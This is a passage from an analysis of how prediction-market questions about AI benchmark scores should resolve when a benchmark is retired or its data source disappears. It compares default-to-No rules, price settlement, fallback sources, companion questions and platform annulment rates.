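| The platform settles at the price just before the announcement | 36 cents |
| A harder test decides, which models pass in 50% of fast cases and 5% of slow ones | 37.5 cents |
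| Moderators settle at a fair estimate of 76% | 48 cents |
| An equally hard test decides | 48 cents |

The default to No has the largest effect on a forecast. The PaperBench market uses this rule, and so does a Kalshi contract on a price index when data is missing at expiry. The rule is unambiguous, but the forecast then has to account for both the chance of a high score and the chance that somebody publishes it.

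Settling at the earlier market price has the same effect as a refund, even though it seems to respect the traders' judgement. Traders who expect this rule know that a retired test will pay them only the current price, so the price falls to 36 cents. Settling at a price from after the announcement would be worse, because traders would only be betting on what that price would be.

In the Manifold discussion *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, one contributor prefers resolving an unclear case to a probability, such as 75% Yes, over cancelling it. Someone objects that using the market price "obviously would not work when traders have anticipated it". The objection is right about the market price. Moderators could avoid the problem by making an honest estimate, but they would have to judge how well models would have done on a test that nobody ran.

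### When a fallback source helps

A fallback source avoids the selection effect if it gives nearly the same score as the original source would have. A second tester who runs the same edition of the benchmark with the same harness would qualify, as would a saved copy of a page that went offline after the deadline. With such a fallback, the question still resolves in the cases of fast progress that annulment would have removed.

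Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell writers to plan for a source that stops publishing. They also say that Metaculus rejects most questions that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve. The expert who worked for Bosse and colleagues needed nearly that long for an ordinary question, so it is better to name a second source than to just tell the moderator to search elsewhere, which could easily take longer than the limit.

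A fallback adds a new dispute when it measures something different than the main rule does. If a FrontierMath question had switched between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's scores for o3, the answer could have changed for reasons unrelated to progress. People can also disagree about whether the fallback applies yet, for example when that depends on whether a leaderboard is "up to date". The market on the ARC Grand Prize before 2027 has a fallback that could contradict its main rule.

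Manifold's *Will AI outperform the best human expert on machine learning R&D?* could run into several of these problems. It depends on whether an AI scores above 1.27 on RE-Bench, with deadlines up to the end of 2028, and takes its scores from AI Digest, whose survey question covered only 2025. Traders gave a 92% chance that an AI would pass that score before 2029. If AI Digest stops collecting scores, the creator could use scores from METR or the AI developers, but would have to decide whether a result on five of the seven tasks is enough. AI Digest accepted a five-task result for 2025, so traders might reasonably expect the creator to accept one too.

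If there is no good fallback, question writers can add a companion question on whether the test will still be in use at the deadline. In the example, a reader who saw 36% on the main question and a 30% chance of retirement could work out that the overall chance was between 25% and 55%. The lower figure assumes that models would have failed in every annulled case, and the upper figure assumes that they would have succeeded in all of them. This range is wide, but it shows the reader that the overall chance may differ from 36%.

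### How often platforms annul questions

Bosse and colleagues found that three in 100 of their automatically generated questions needed annulment, from which they estimate a rate of 3.9%, with a 95% interval of 1.1% to 8.4%. They compare this with roughly 8% on Metaculus, which FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* attributes to "ambiguity or other issues". The comparison favors the generated questions because filters had removed nearly 90% of the 14,073 candidates, and all the remaining questions were due to resolve within about three months.

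For benchmarks, the reasons for the three failures matter more than the rate. Two questions relied on sources that didn't publish the required data, which a careful question writer could have checked at the start. In the third, a US government shutdown stopped the data collection. Only this kind of failure becomes more likely the longer a question stays open. If such interruptions affect 1% of questions per quarter, they affect about 8% over two years, though a single case is very weak evidence for that rate.

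A low annulment rate can also mean the resolver is too willing to answer. Bosse and colleagues' automatic system annulled only five of its 1,499 questions, though a rate of 3.9% implies about 58. In the sample the expert checked, it caught one of the three questions that should have been annulled. Its main agents, running on Gemini 3 Pro, would have annulled none, because they tended to accept search results without checking whether the rules allowed the source. A moderator who copies the top score from an abandoned leaderboard makes a similar mistake.

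None of these rates is specific to benchmark questions. One of the 11 questions in AI Digest's survey ended without an answer, but all five benchmark questions resolved.

At an annulment rate of 8%, the selection effect is usually small. Even if every annulled question would have resolved Yes, a 48% chance of Yes across all questions would only fall to about 43% among those not annulled. But the annulment rate could be much higher for a test whose best scores are close to the ceiling, like the two SWE-bench editions that OpenAI advised against in 2026. A forecast of a score on such a test should include a separate estimate of how likely the test is to last until the deadline.
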